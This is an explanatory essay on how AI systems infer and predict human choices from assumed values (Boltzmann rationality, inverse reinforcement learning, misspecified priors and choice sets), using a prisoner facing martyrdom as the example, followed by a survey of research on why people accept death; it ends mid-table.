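# When AI assumes that people always avoid death, and the problem of inferring values from behaviour

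## How a machine predicts a person from assumed values

Many computer systems have to predict what people will do. A navigation service predicts which road a driver will prefer, and a household robot predicts whether a person wants help or wants it out of the way. One standard way to build such a predictor is to write down what people want, add a rule that links wants to actions, and compute which action is most likely. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers all use versions of this method. If the account of what people want is wrong, the prediction can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

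A model of people may include the self-preservation assumption, which is that they will not knowingly choose an option that leads to their death. This is a good guess about most people most of the time, but not about a martyr or a patient who refuses a life-saving transfusion on religious grounds, because they value something more than life.

A thought experiment shows the problem. A court tells a prisoner to renounce his faith or die, and a system must predict which he will choose. The system assumes that people avoid death, so it predicts that he will renounce. He refuses, and dies. The system may have had every outward fact right, down to the judge's record of carrying out threats, and still the prediction failed, because the values it started from were not the prisoner's. (The subject is what machines assume about people, not whether machines protect themselves.)

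### Wants, beliefs and the link to action

A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. The prisoner faces two outcomes, life without his faith and death with it, and he prefers the one with the higher number. For some purposes only the order of the numbers matters, but prediction also depends on the gaps between them. If one man slightly prefers death to renouncing his faith and another finds renouncing unthinkable, both rank the outcomes in the same order, but a modeller would expect the first man to waver.

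Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act from numerical feedback, divides utility into rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and these numbers are added up over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. This suits the case of a prisoner held for weeks, because each day in the cell adds a negative reward, each interrogation requires a new decision, and execution ends the sum. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, or with what probability. The prisoner's policy might be "refuse at every interrogation" or "refuse until they bring out the instruments".

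A person's actions depend on beliefs as well as values. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from belief-desire psychology, the everyday theory that people choose efficient means to what they want, given what they believe. The same refusal can come from very different beliefs. A prisoner who thinks the court is bluffing may refuse although he would do almost anything to live. Another may expect a life after death, and so see execution as a much smaller loss than an outsider would suppose. Formal models often leave out such differences in belief. The model that Baker and colleagues tested gives the agent a full view of its surroundings, so its beliefs match the facts and any surprising action has to come from its goals or from error.

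The last component is a behavioural model, the assumed link between what an agent wants and what it does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common ones. In the strictest, the agent always takes the best action. In the second, it chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions more likely than worse ones. In the third, called maximal causal entropy, it pursues reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

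### The Boltzmann rule

Strict optimality is a brittle assumption about people, since one slip refutes it. The usual replacement is an agent that is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility times a number β. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state the rule for a choice set, the options an observer believes the agent was choosing among. In simplified form, the probability of choosing option c is

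P(c) = exp(β · U(c)) / Σ exp(β · U(c′))

where U is the utility function and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. With only two options this reduces to

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(refuse) − U(renounce)]))

so that nothing matters except the gap between the two utilities, multiplied by β.

β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At zero the prisoner's choice is a coin toss, whatever he values. As β grows, even a small gap makes the better option nearly certain. But "better" here means better according to the utilities that the modeller wrote down. If those rank renouncing above refusing, a higher β only makes the system more confident that he will renounce, and a lower one can at most bring the forecast down to even odds. No positive value of β makes refusal the likelier choice. That has to come from U.

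Jeon and colleagues account for the randomness in the rule by deriving it from a "satisficing" agent, one that settles for a choice within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. Economists explain the randomness differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys decades of work that uses the same formula under the name multinomial logit. In this work, the person always picks what is best for him, but his choices look random to the analyst, who cannot see the private "shocks" to his preferences.

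The economists' reading treats the prisoner's refusal as a choice made for unseen reasons, which sounds kinder to him but does little to account for his faith. The standard model represents those reasons as shocks that average zero and do not carry over from one period to the next, whereas a religious commitment is steady and favours the same choice each time. His faith can therefore enter the model only through the utility function.

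The rule is not confined to textbooks. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a program learns a reward function from their verdicts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the two-option formula as the usual model of those verdicts, and note that developers typically hold β constant, as if every judgment were equally reliable. (Their own proposal is to lower β for comparisons that probably reflect a cognitive bias.)

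Nobody in this literature thinks the rule describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate say that all three standard behavioural models misdescribe how human preferences relate to behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will build a fully accurate model outside narrow domains. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the rule also ignores the limits of human reasoning, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know exactly what every option is worth to make mistakes at the rate the rule predicts.

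### From behaviour back to values

So far the reasoning has run from values to behaviour, which is prediction. It can also run the other way. Suppose the prisoner paid a heavy fine last year when a single signature would have spared him. That is evidence about what he values, and Bayes' rule says how much:

P(U | c) ∝ P(c | U) · P(U)

P(U) is the prior, the weight an observer gives to each possible utility function before seeing anything. P(c | U) is the Boltzmann probability of the observed choice if U is the true utility function. To update its belief, the observer multiplies the two for each utility function and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A man who puts his faith first is more likely to pay the fine than a man who puts comfort first, so seeing him pay shifts the weight toward faith.

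Economists were the first of these groups to turn this into a method. Paul Samuelson pioneered the theory of revealed preference in 1938, when economists wrote freely about utility functions they could not measure. He worked from purchases instead. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when he could have afforded another reveals that he prefers the first. Later economists extended the idea to choices between distinct alternatives, and then to sequences of such choices. Rawat and Rust identify Daniel McFadden's 1973 work and John Rust's 1987 work as the landmarks.

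Machine learning researchers came to the problem of inferring values from behaviour through robotics and the study of animals. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed it as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Part of the appeal was that it is hard to write down a reward function for a complicated task and often easier to show a machine how a person does it.

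Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in which they presented three algorithms and warned of what they call degeneracy, where a large set of different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. This is a problem of identifiability, the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the reward functions, preferring the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies.

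Rawat and Rust describe later work on Google Maps that fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published application of the method. Jeon and colleagues broaden what counts as a choice. In their account, a person who switches off a robot in a panic has chosen that over letting it continue, and shoes lined up neatly by a door are evidence that somebody wanted them that way.

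Cognitive scientists proposed that people interpret one another's behaviour in much the same way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, modelled an observer who infers an agent's goal and then predicts what the agent will do when the surroundings change. Their 2009 paper tested this approach, which they called inverse planning. Sixteen people at MIT watched a dot move through simple mazes toward one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The best model allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, and its estimates correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.97.

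A simple rule that looked only at the dot's latest move did almost as well, reaching 0.96, and its predictions differed from the model's mainly on a small group of trials designed to separate them. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where participants judged the dot's earlier goals with hindsight: the model reached 0.95 and the rule 0.91. The experiments support the idea that people infer goals by assuming roughly rational action, at least for dots in mazes, but they do not show that people would correctly infer a martyr's goals.

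Baker and colleagues also give a formula that combines inferring goals from actions with predicting actions from goals. The observer works out what the agent would do next under each possible goal, then averages those predictions, weighting each goal by how likely it is given the agent's past behaviour. A system could treat the prisoner the same way, using the fine to infer the prisoner's goals and then predicting the prisoner's behaviour at the trial. Whether that works depends on which goals the modeller included.

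### Where the assumption can sit

The self-preservation assumption can be part of the utility function, the prior or the choice set. The system's forecast for the prisoner may be the same in each case, but what it can learn from his refusal differs.

The assumption that people always avoid death enters the utility function as a large, fixed penalty on death, the same for everyone. Modellers commonly set penalties by hand. Baker and colleagues, for example, penalized the agent in their mazes for each step and for standing still, to capture a wish for steady progress. A penalty on death can also arise unintentionally. If a model assigns a reward to each day a person is alive and nothing afterwards, death forfeits all the later rewards, which has the effect of a penalty.

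If the penalty for death is finite, the model still allows for refusal. It can even predict refusal correctly if it also has a term for faith that can grow large enough to outweigh the penalty. But the system does not learn the penalty, so no number of refusals will reduce it. Without such a term for faith, the system has to attribute the refusal to something else, such as a low β.

The prior can contain the assumption that people always avoid death, even if the model assigns death no explicit penalty. The hypothesis space is the set of explanations a learner can consider, and a modeller might fill it only with utility functions that put survival first and differ in how much they value money or comfort. "Faith above life" then has a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule updates that weight by multiplying it, so it stays at zero after the fine, the refusal and a hundred further refusals. A prior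 of one in a million would be a much milder fault, because enough evidence could overcome it. A learner's model is called misspecified when the truth lies outside what it can express.

A harmless example comes from the maze experiments, where one of the models that Baker and colleagues compared allowed the dot only a single fixed goal. The model could not represent a change of mind or an errand on the way, so it could explain a detour only as noise, and it matched people's judgments best with β set low. Its correlation with those judgments in the first experiment was 0.82, the lowest of the four models. Models with a richer set of goals matched the judgments better and needed less noise.

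Finally, the modeller can remove fatal options from the choice set, the economists' term for the list of feasible actions in a situation. An engineer may do this just to save computation, dropping actions they think no sensible person would take. The sum in the Boltzmann formula then has no term for refusal, so the probability of refusal is exactly zero, however devout the prisoner is and whatever the value of β.

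Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, treat the list of options as an assumption that can be wrong even when the rest of the model is right. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive, brightly wrapped peanuts and buys them. A robot that assumes he also saw the cheap ones concludes that he likes bright wrapping. The prisoner's case is the reverse, because the observer's list omits an option the prisoner has. Freedman and colleagues consider this kind of error easy to detect once the person takes the missing option, since the system then observes something its model rules out. They recommend that the system fall back on a safe default when this happens.

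The alarm comes too late in the prisoner's case, because it goes off only when he refuses, which is what the system had to predict. Earlier cases would not have helped if those prisoners renounced. When "renounce" is the only option the system considers, every utility function gives it a probability of one, so the system learns nothing about a prisoner's values from seeing him renounce.

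## The arithmetic of a wrong prediction

Suppose the system that forecasts the prisoner's choice assigns a utility of −10 to death and 0 to renouncing his faith, with β equal to 1. These numbers, like every other utility in the example, are illustrative. Nobody has measured what the prisoner's faith is worth to him, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utilities do not fully capture human motivation. But the numbers can show how one wrong value leads to a wrong prediction even when the calculation is correct.

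Setting β at 1 is a weaker assumption than it seems, because the forecasts depend only on β times the utility gap. Doubling β and halving every utility would leave them unchanged. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual model of people's comparisons leaves β out, which amounts to setting it at 1. Choices alone do not determine β, so researchers who want to estimate it need a reward function to calibrate it against.

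### One wrong entry

The system first works out the gap between the two utilities, then the probability:

U(refuse) − U(renounce) = −10 − 0 = −10

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e¹⁰) ≈ 1 / 22,027 ≈ 0.005%

For the prisoner himself, renouncing costs 12. Death costs him 10, just as the system assumed. His own gap therefore has the opposite sign:

U(refuse) − U(renounce) = −10 − (−12) = 2

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 1 / 1.135 ≈ 88%

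Given a thousand prisoners like him, the system would expect none to refuse, and about 880 would. Yet it has their fear of death exactly right, and an engineer who checked only that part of the model would find no fault in it. The whole error comes from the zero beside the prisoner's faith. (He is no fanatic on these numbers, either. About one time in eight he gives way, because the Boltzmann rule sometimes has him choose the option he likes less.)

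### Raising the threat

Now the court threatens a slower execution, which raises the cost of refusing from 10 to 12. The system's gap widens to −12, and its forecast of refusal drops from one in 22,000 to about one in 163,000. For the prisoner, the two costs are now equal, so the true probability of refusal is 50 per cent. The threat has made him much more likely to submit, but still far less likely than the system predicts.

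So far the cost of renouncing has stayed at 12 whatever the court does, but it might rise with the threat. Giving in to a crueller court may feel like a worse or more humiliating betrayal, and researchers have reported cases in which threats and offers harden refusal. In the last three rows of the table below, the threat raises the cost of renouncing.

| Cost of refusing | Cost of renouncing, for the prisoner | System's forecast of refusal | True probability of refusal |
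|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.005% | 88% |
| 12 | 12 | 0.0006% | 50% |
| 14 | 12 | 0.00008% | 12% |
| 12 | 13 | 0.0006% | 73% |
| 12 | 14 | 0.0006% | 88% |
| 12 | 15 | 0.0006% | 95% |

The court gains as long as each extra unit of threat adds less than one unit to the cost of renouncing. If it adds exactly one unit, the extra cruelty achieves nothing, and if it adds more, the cruelty backfires. In the last row, the court has added 2 to the cost of refusing and 3 to the cost of renouncing, and the prisoner is more likely to refuse than he was before. The system's forecast is the same in all three of those rows because it holds the cost of renouncing at zero.

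### Why the cost of death cannot be infinite

Someone who believes that people always avoid death might object that 10 is far too low and that the figure should be infinite. The Boltzmann formula would then give refusal a probability of exactly zero, however much the prisoner values his faith, as long as that value is finite. An infinite figure therefore predicts a martyr's behaviour badly, and it does the same for everyone else, because people run small risks of death every day.

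Decision theorists handle risk with expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes. An infinite loss stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor choosing among three medicines for a disease that kills if untreated. All three cure it, but the first has a 20 per cent chance of a fatal reaction, the second a 1 per cent chance and the third a chance of one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the third. Smith is writing about what morality permits, but a system that used the same arithmetic to predict behaviour could not predict which medicine a patient would choose, or explain why anyone would risk a fatal crash by driving to a pharmacy for headache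 pills.

Economists have measured how much money people want in return for accepting a small risk of death. They call the result the value of a statistical life, an unfortunate name because it is a price for small risks, not for lives. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA adds that this does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

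The most widely cited estimates come from wages, though others come from surveys or from what people pay for smoke detectors or safer cars. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) describes the wage method. Economists match each worker to the death rate for his or her industry and occupation, then estimate how much pay rises with that rate when other characteristics of the worker and the job are held equal. If they measure risk in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, they multiply the proportional rise in pay for one extra death per 100,000 by the average hourly wage, the average hours worked in a year, and 100,000.

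The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Kniesner and Viscusi report that 4 in every 100,000 workers in American private industry died of job injuries in 2019. People take these jobs, and at the department's rate the risk they accept is worth a modest sum, about $570 a year on average and about $3,300 in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, where 23 in every 100,000 workers died.

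The official figure is less certain than its decimal point suggests. It is derived from an average of nine wage studies, and the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains that officials left out two others because their results were implausibly high. Kniesner and Viscusi reproduce a summary of 1,025 estimates in which the median is a little under $10 million, but more than 5% are below zero and 5% are above $35 million. Workers may also misjudge the dangers they face, although Kniesner and Viscusi think the evidence that beliefs track real risks is quite strong. Agencies also don't always use such figures. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the EPA has stopped, for now, putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considers the estimates too uncertain.

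None of this supports treating death as an infinite loss. Any finite figure refutes that assumption, because no wage could make up for even a tiny chance of an infinite loss. Adding that people ignore risks below some threshold doesn't help. If the threshold were above the usual job risks, workers would need no extra pay to accept them, and if it were below, nobody would take the jobs.

The prisoner's 10 can't be worked out from the $14.2 million, though. The Department of Transportation assumes that payments rise in proportion to risk only while the risks are small, and warns that this no longer holds once the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income. It also uses one value for everybody, regardless of age, income or the kind of risk. EPA (2024) says that an ideal figure would come from the preferences of the people a policy affects, but that time and money rarely allow it.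 An average may be good enough for deciding whether to build a crash barrier that thousands of drivers will pass, but it is little use for forecasting one man's answer to a court.

### Finite costs and strict rankings

Treating death as a finite loss fits the worker's choice, and it fits the martyr's too if the model has a separate term for his faith. But suppose the court offers the prisoner a third option, a month of interrogation. If he holds out, he goes free, and if he breaks, he will have renounced his faith, a loss of 12. Ignoring the suffering of the month itself, his expected loss is 12 times the chance that he breaks. This is less than 10, the loss from certain death, whenever that chance is below five in six. A man with these values would therefore accept an 80 per cent chance of renouncing his faith to escape certain death for it.

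A believer might find that absurd. The result follows from continuity, the assumption in decision theory that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. People who take paid risks with their lives behave roughly as continuity requires, but people who put faith before everything else may not.

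The alternative is a strict ranking, which philosophers call lexical priority. Each outcome gets a list of scores instead of a single number, and the second scores matter only if the first scores tie. If faith comes first and life second, renouncing scores (−1, 0) and refusing and dying scores (0, −1), so the prisoner refuses. A crueller execution changes only the second score, so no threat to his life can change his choice. However, the Boltzmann rule can't use this ranking to model a man who wavers, because it needs a single number for each option.

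Strict rankings handle small risks better than infinite penalties do. Smith points out that if the doctor's first score is the patient's survival, the three medicines score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor chooses the safest. But strict rankings go wrong when avoiding a small risk to the first value means a large loss of the second. Suppose the prisoner falls ill, and the only medicine that will save him has a one in 100 million chance of causing a delirium in which he would renounce his faith. If faith strictly comes first, and a delirious renunciation counts, he must decline the medicine and die.

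Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds fault with three ways to answer cases like this. A person could let the higher value win however small the risk to it, which means refusing the medicine. He could let it win only when the violation is certain, but almost nothing is certain, so the ranking would hardly ever matter. Or he could set a threshold. Suppose the prisoner will accept a risk of betraying his faith below 10 per cent if his life depends on it. The court gives him two vaguely worded statements, each with an independent 9 per cent chance of amounting to a renunciation. Under his rule he may sign each statement, whether or not he signs the other, but he may not sign both, because together they carry a risk of about 17 per cent.

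Smith tries to save the threshold by judging a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. A predictor can more simply keep the weights finite and let each added harm count for less than the one before, an option Smith mentions in passing but rejects for moral theory. Suppose the prisoner gives death a weight of 10, the first added cruelty 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on, and gives renouncing his faith a weight of 12. The total for refusing stays below 11 however many cruelties the court adds, so he prefers refusal under every threat, and his probability of refusing never falls below 73 per cent. Smith objects that such a scale gives different weight to the wellbeing of different people, since the hundredth headache counts for less than the first. That objection doesn't apply when all the harms fall on one man. For prediction, finite weights with a separate term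 for faith therefore look like the best of the three forms, because they allow for the paid risk, for the prisoner who wavers and for the one whom no threat is likely to move.

### What a one per cent prior buys

A modeller who has the right form for the utilities still has to decide how likely it is that a given prisoner puts faith above life. Let the system consider two hypotheses. On the first, "life outweighs faith", the probability of refusal is 0.005 per cent. On the second, "faith outweighs life", it is 88 per cent. The system starts out 99 per cent sure of the first. The prisoner refuses, and the judge, instead of having him executed at once, sends him back to his cell to be asked again in the morning. Bayes' rule gives

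P(faith outweighs life | refusal) = (0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.000045) ≈ 99.5%

One refusal is almost 20,000 times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, which far outweighs the prior odds of 99 to 1 against the second. The update would be less decisive if the system also considered other explanations, such as that the prisoner thinks the court is bluffing.

Considering both hypotheses barely improves the first forecast. Before the prisoner has answered, the system averages over the two and gives refusal a probability of about 0.9 per cent, so his refusal is still unexpected. Once he refuses, the same calculation gives about 88 per cent for a refusal the next morning. If he had renounced his faith on the first day, the weight on "faith outweighs life" would have fallen only from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. Submission is weak evidence against that hypothesis,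 since even a devout prisoner sometimes gives way, and a later refusal would still raise its probability to about 96 per cent.

A system with an even lower prior for "faith outweighs life", such as one in a million, can still recover. The first refusal raises the probability to only about 2 per cent, but the second raises it to 99.7 per cent. With a prior of zero, the system keeps giving the next refusal a probability of 0.005 per cent, however many refusals it has observed.

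A low β can distort the inference nearly as much as a low prior. Suppose an engineer decides that people facing execution are too frightened to choose reliably, and sets β at 0.1 for them. Refusal then has a probability of 27 per cent if life outweighs faith and 55 per cent if faith outweighs life, so it is only about twice as likely if faith outweighs life. One refusal raises the probability that faith outweighs life from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for doubtful judgments, which makes sense when a bias has distorted them, but doing so for the prisoner would discount the one answer that shows what he values.

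## Why some people knowingly accept death

The prisoner's faith was worth 12 only because the example needed a number bigger than 10. Psychologists, anthropologists and economists have tried to find out what outweighs survival for real people. Some point to values that a person refuses to trade away, some to a bond with a group, and some to rewards that an outsider overlooks. Much of the research concerns war and terrorism, so it is an imperfect guide to a prisoner whose only offence is refusing to recant. Most of it also measures what people say they would do rather than what they do.

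### Values that people refuse to sell

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for material gain. It can be secular, as with democracy or a homeland. Early laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, left some doubt about whether anyone really holds such values. Participants were outraged when experimenters asked them to put a price on what they held sacred, but they gave way so easily that some researchers called the values "pseudosacred".

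In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise, but the researchers counted a value as sacred only for those who rejected compromise over it no matter how much their people would gain. They found that 46 per cent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and about 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

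Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank in the basic version. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third left out the money, but the Palestinians would give up their right of return.

The sweeteners made participants who merely had a strong preference against compromise less angry and less inclined to support violence against the deal, as an economist would expect, but they made those who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side made this second group less hostile. Among the students it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, and among the settlers it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter, although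 it did not seem to make anybody more confident that the deal would work.

A separate, finite weight for faith was enough to explain the prisoner's refusal, but it can't reproduce this result by itself. If money has a positive value that adds to the total, a bigger offer must make acceptance more likely. A modeller has to let the offer itself make giving in worse, as the crueller threats did in some rows of the earlier table. Ginges and colleagues think that people who refuse to weigh a sacred value against money can still weigh it against another sacred value.

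The money in these experiments was imaginary, though, so participants lost nothing by refusing a billion. The researchers recorded anger and support for violence, but not how anyone behaved. They also tested offers rather than threats, so the court cannot use their results to predict what a crueller execution would achieve.

Scott Atran, an anthropologist on that team, later developed the idea of the devoted actor, a person who acts for sacred values and a group they are fused with, and who gives little weight to what they might lose. Atran (2017) describes such people as bound by duty, defending what they cherish regardless of the likely risks or rewards.

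Governments have an interest in knowing whether some people will knowingly accept death. In September 2014 President Obama agreed with his intelligence director that the United States had underestimated the Islamic State (ISIS) and overestimated the Iraqi army, because the will to fight was "an imponderable". In *The devoted actor's will to fight*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2017) tried to measure it. Early in 2016 they interviewed 56 fighters who had faced ISIS at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq: 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen.

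The researchers showed each fighter pictures of a small circle, representing himself, and a larger one, representing a group, with different degrees of overlap. They counted him as fused with the group only if he picked the picture of total overlap. They also counted how many of five extreme acts, including dying, letting his family suffer and harming civilians, he said he would accept for his values. Then they separated the group and the value on a screen, and he had to drag his own circle to one or the other.

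Eighty-six per cent of the fighters put at least one value above a group, and 59 per cent put one above their own family. Those who did so also said they would accept more of the five acts. More than 77 per cent of 545 people in Spain who took a similar test online chose family.

Fighters were also willing to make more sacrifices the more they thought their own side surpassed ISIS in "spiritual" strength, by which they meant conviction. The perceived gap in men and weapons did not reliably predict this willingness. Together, the two perceived gaps accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in the fighters' willingness to make sacrifices. *Spiritual over physical formidability* (Tossell et al., 2022) later reported a similar link between a person's own conviction and their will to fight, in 11 studies with 3,285 participants in six countries.

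Whether devotion sent the men to the front is harder to establish, because all 56 counted as devoted actors and the study had nobody to compare them with. The Spanish studies did have a comparison group, and the combination that defines a devoted actor had a small effect in them. In one, 816 people answered questions about Spain and democracy. When researchers had reminded them of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, those who were fused with Spain and also held democracy sacred expressed the most willingness to make sacrifices, but the combination explained only about 2 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

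The evidence goes beyond questionnaire answers, since more than half of the fighters had been wounded in battle. The wounded expressed more willingness to make sacrifices than the others, which Gómez and colleagues take as a sign that the fighters' words match their actions. This is some evidence, but a man can be wounded without having accepted death, and the wound itself may have made him more willing to make sacrifices.

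### Dying for a group

All of those fighters had a group as well as a value, and some researchers think the group is what explains their willingness to die. The psychologist William Swann and several colleagues developed the idea of identity fusion, a visceral sense of oneness with a group. People who identify with a group in the ordinary way see themselves as interchangeable members of a category, whereas fused people keep a strong sense of self and take an attack on the group personally.

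*Dying for the group* (Whitehouse, 2018) proposes a general theory of self-sacrifice based on fusion. On this theory, people feel that they share an essence with others because they have gone through the same life-changing ordeal or because they believe they share ancestry. This feeling produces fusion, which makes the others seem like kin. When an enemy threatens the group, a fused person is ready to fight and, if necessary, die for it.

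Fusion matters for predicting behaviour. In an experiment published in 2009, Swann and colleagues asked some participants whether they would defend themselves against a threat before asking what they would do for their group. Thinking about themselves made strongly fused people more willing to make sacrifices to defend the group, but had no such effect on people who identified with the group without being fused to it. A court that urges a fused prisoner to think of himself might therefore strengthen his refusal.

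Whitehouse's best-known evidence comes from the Libyan uprising of 2011. A former colonel who joined the rebels in Misrata told him that they had phoned their friends and asked whether they wanted to die. Whitehouse and his colleagues interviewed 179 insurgents in the city, half of them frontline fighters and half people who supplied them. Nearly all reported the highest possible fusion with their families, their closest friends and the battalions, so the researchers made them choose one group. The frontline fighters were nearly twice as likely as the suppliers to choose fellow revolutionaries over family.

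The interviews can't show whether battle created the bond or the bond drew men into battle. Whitehouse therefore also cites a survey of 380 American veterans of the Vietnam War, reasoning that conventional troops do not choose their postings. Veterans who reported more intense suffering in combat were more fused with their fellow fighters, and the more fused they were, the more willing they were to sacrifice for other veterans.

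Several critics accept that fusion is a cause but not that it is the only one. Boudry (2018), in *Dying for your group, or for your ideas?*, argues that it fails to explain people who die for heartfelt beliefs, such as jihadi attackers and members of some cults. Kiper and Sosis (2018) would add political conditions and features of the religion itself. Crimston and Hornsey (2018), in *Extreme self-sacrifice beyond fusion*, point to people willing to fight and die for others with whom they share no ancestry. Gómez and colleagues object that the Libyan study included no questions about values, so it could not have found that they mattered.

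Whitehouse replies that a belief may become sacred because of its tie to the group, in which case fusion is still the motive. He also criticises how his rivals measure sacred values, because their questions resemble those used to measure willingness to sacrifice, which the values are supposed to explain. He cites research on Palestinian Muslims in which frequent mosque attendance predicted a stated willingness to die for their religion, but frequent prayer did not. This supports the view that the motive is attachment to the group rather than belief in the doctrine, although how often people pray is an imperfect measure of how firmly they believe.

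The writings of 661 Japanese pilots who died in suicide attacks during the Second World War fit the theory less comfortably. Whitehouse reports an analysis in which the pilots wrote much more about dying for the nation or the emperor than about helping their close relatives. Yet he suspects that only a bond with people one actually knows may be able to move anyone to such a sacrifice. (Then again, wartime letters may repeat what the pilots' superiors wanted to read.)

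Whitehouse says the theory would fail if fusion and threat together turned out to be poor predictors of who is actually willing to fight and die, as opposed to who says they are. Most of the studies he draws on rely on self-report and hypothetical choices, and nobody knows how strongly suicide attackers were fused with their groups.

### Martyrdom as a rational choice

Economists usually still assume that people who accept death weigh costs against benefits, and look for a benefit large enough to outweigh dying. In *Hard Targets*, Berman and Laitin (2005) begin by asking what a suicide attacker would have to believe to count as rational.

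The obvious reason to accept death is belief in an afterlife, and even a weak belief can be enough. Suppose the system correctly assumed that the prisoner loses 10 by dying and nothing by renouncing his faith. But he also thinks there is a one in ten chance of an afterlife worth 200, open only to those who refuse to renounce their faith. The expected utility of refusing is then 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10, so he refuses. The system had his values right, and its error was about his beliefs.

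Belief in heaven can't explain every case, however. According to Whitehouse, secular organisations carried out most suicide attacks at least until 2000. Gómez and colleagues report that the avowedly secular fighters of the Kurdistan Workers' Party were the only force that held its ground against ISIS in the summer of 2014. Some economists doubt that hope of heaven was the main motive even for Christian martyrs in the Roman Empire and Muslim Spain, who could expect other believers to venerate them on earth.

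Azam (2005), in *Suicide-bombing as inter-generational investment*, looks for the reward in the lives of those who come after. In his model, the present generation cares about the next one, and an attack today raises the chance that the next one will enjoy some public good. Put very simply, a person accepts death when

a · Δp · B > L

where L is what the person loses by dying, B is the benefit to the next generation, Δp is the amount by which the sacrifice raises the chance of that benefit, and a is how much the person cares about those who will receive it.

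Azam uses the model to explain an earlier finding that Hezbollah's suicide attackers came disproportionately from wealthy families and had more schooling than average. Education should deter them by giving them more to lose, but Azam suggests that it also makes people care more about the next generation, so that a rises along with L. The finding could also be explained by organisations choosing educated recruits because they expect them to be more reliable.

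The weak point in the formula is Δp, because one death hardly ever decides whether a nation becomes independent. If independence comes, every family's children benefit, whoever died for it. A parent who considered only his own children's interests would therefore leave the sacrifice to somebody else.

In *The Market for Martyrs*, Iannaccone (2006) treats martyrdom as an exchange between the person who dies and the people who benefit. He argues that such markets rarely flourish because few groups want martyrs, not because volunteers are scarce. A group has to recruit, shape and reward the volunteers, and Iannaccone thinks that only very special groups can offer large enough social and symbolic rewards. If he is right, sacrifices should stop when such a group disappears, even if everyone's beliefs stay the same.

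Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, argues that the reward is solidarity. In his account, people give up some independence of belief to belong to a close-knit group, and someone who gives up enough of it adopts the leader's goals. He then weighs his choices by different values from the ones he started with. This resembles identity fusion, but Wintrobe explains it as the result of a series of trades that each seemed worthwhile at the time.

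An economist can make any refusal fit the cost-benefit assumption by supposing a large enough hidden reward. These accounts therefore help a forecaster only where they predict what would change a person's answer. The table applies them to the prisoner, but only roughly, since none of these researchers wrote about him.

| Change in the prisoner's situation | Sacred values | Identity fusion | Expected reward |
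|---|---|---|---|
| The court offers him money as well as his life | Firmer refusal | No clear effect | Weaker refusal |
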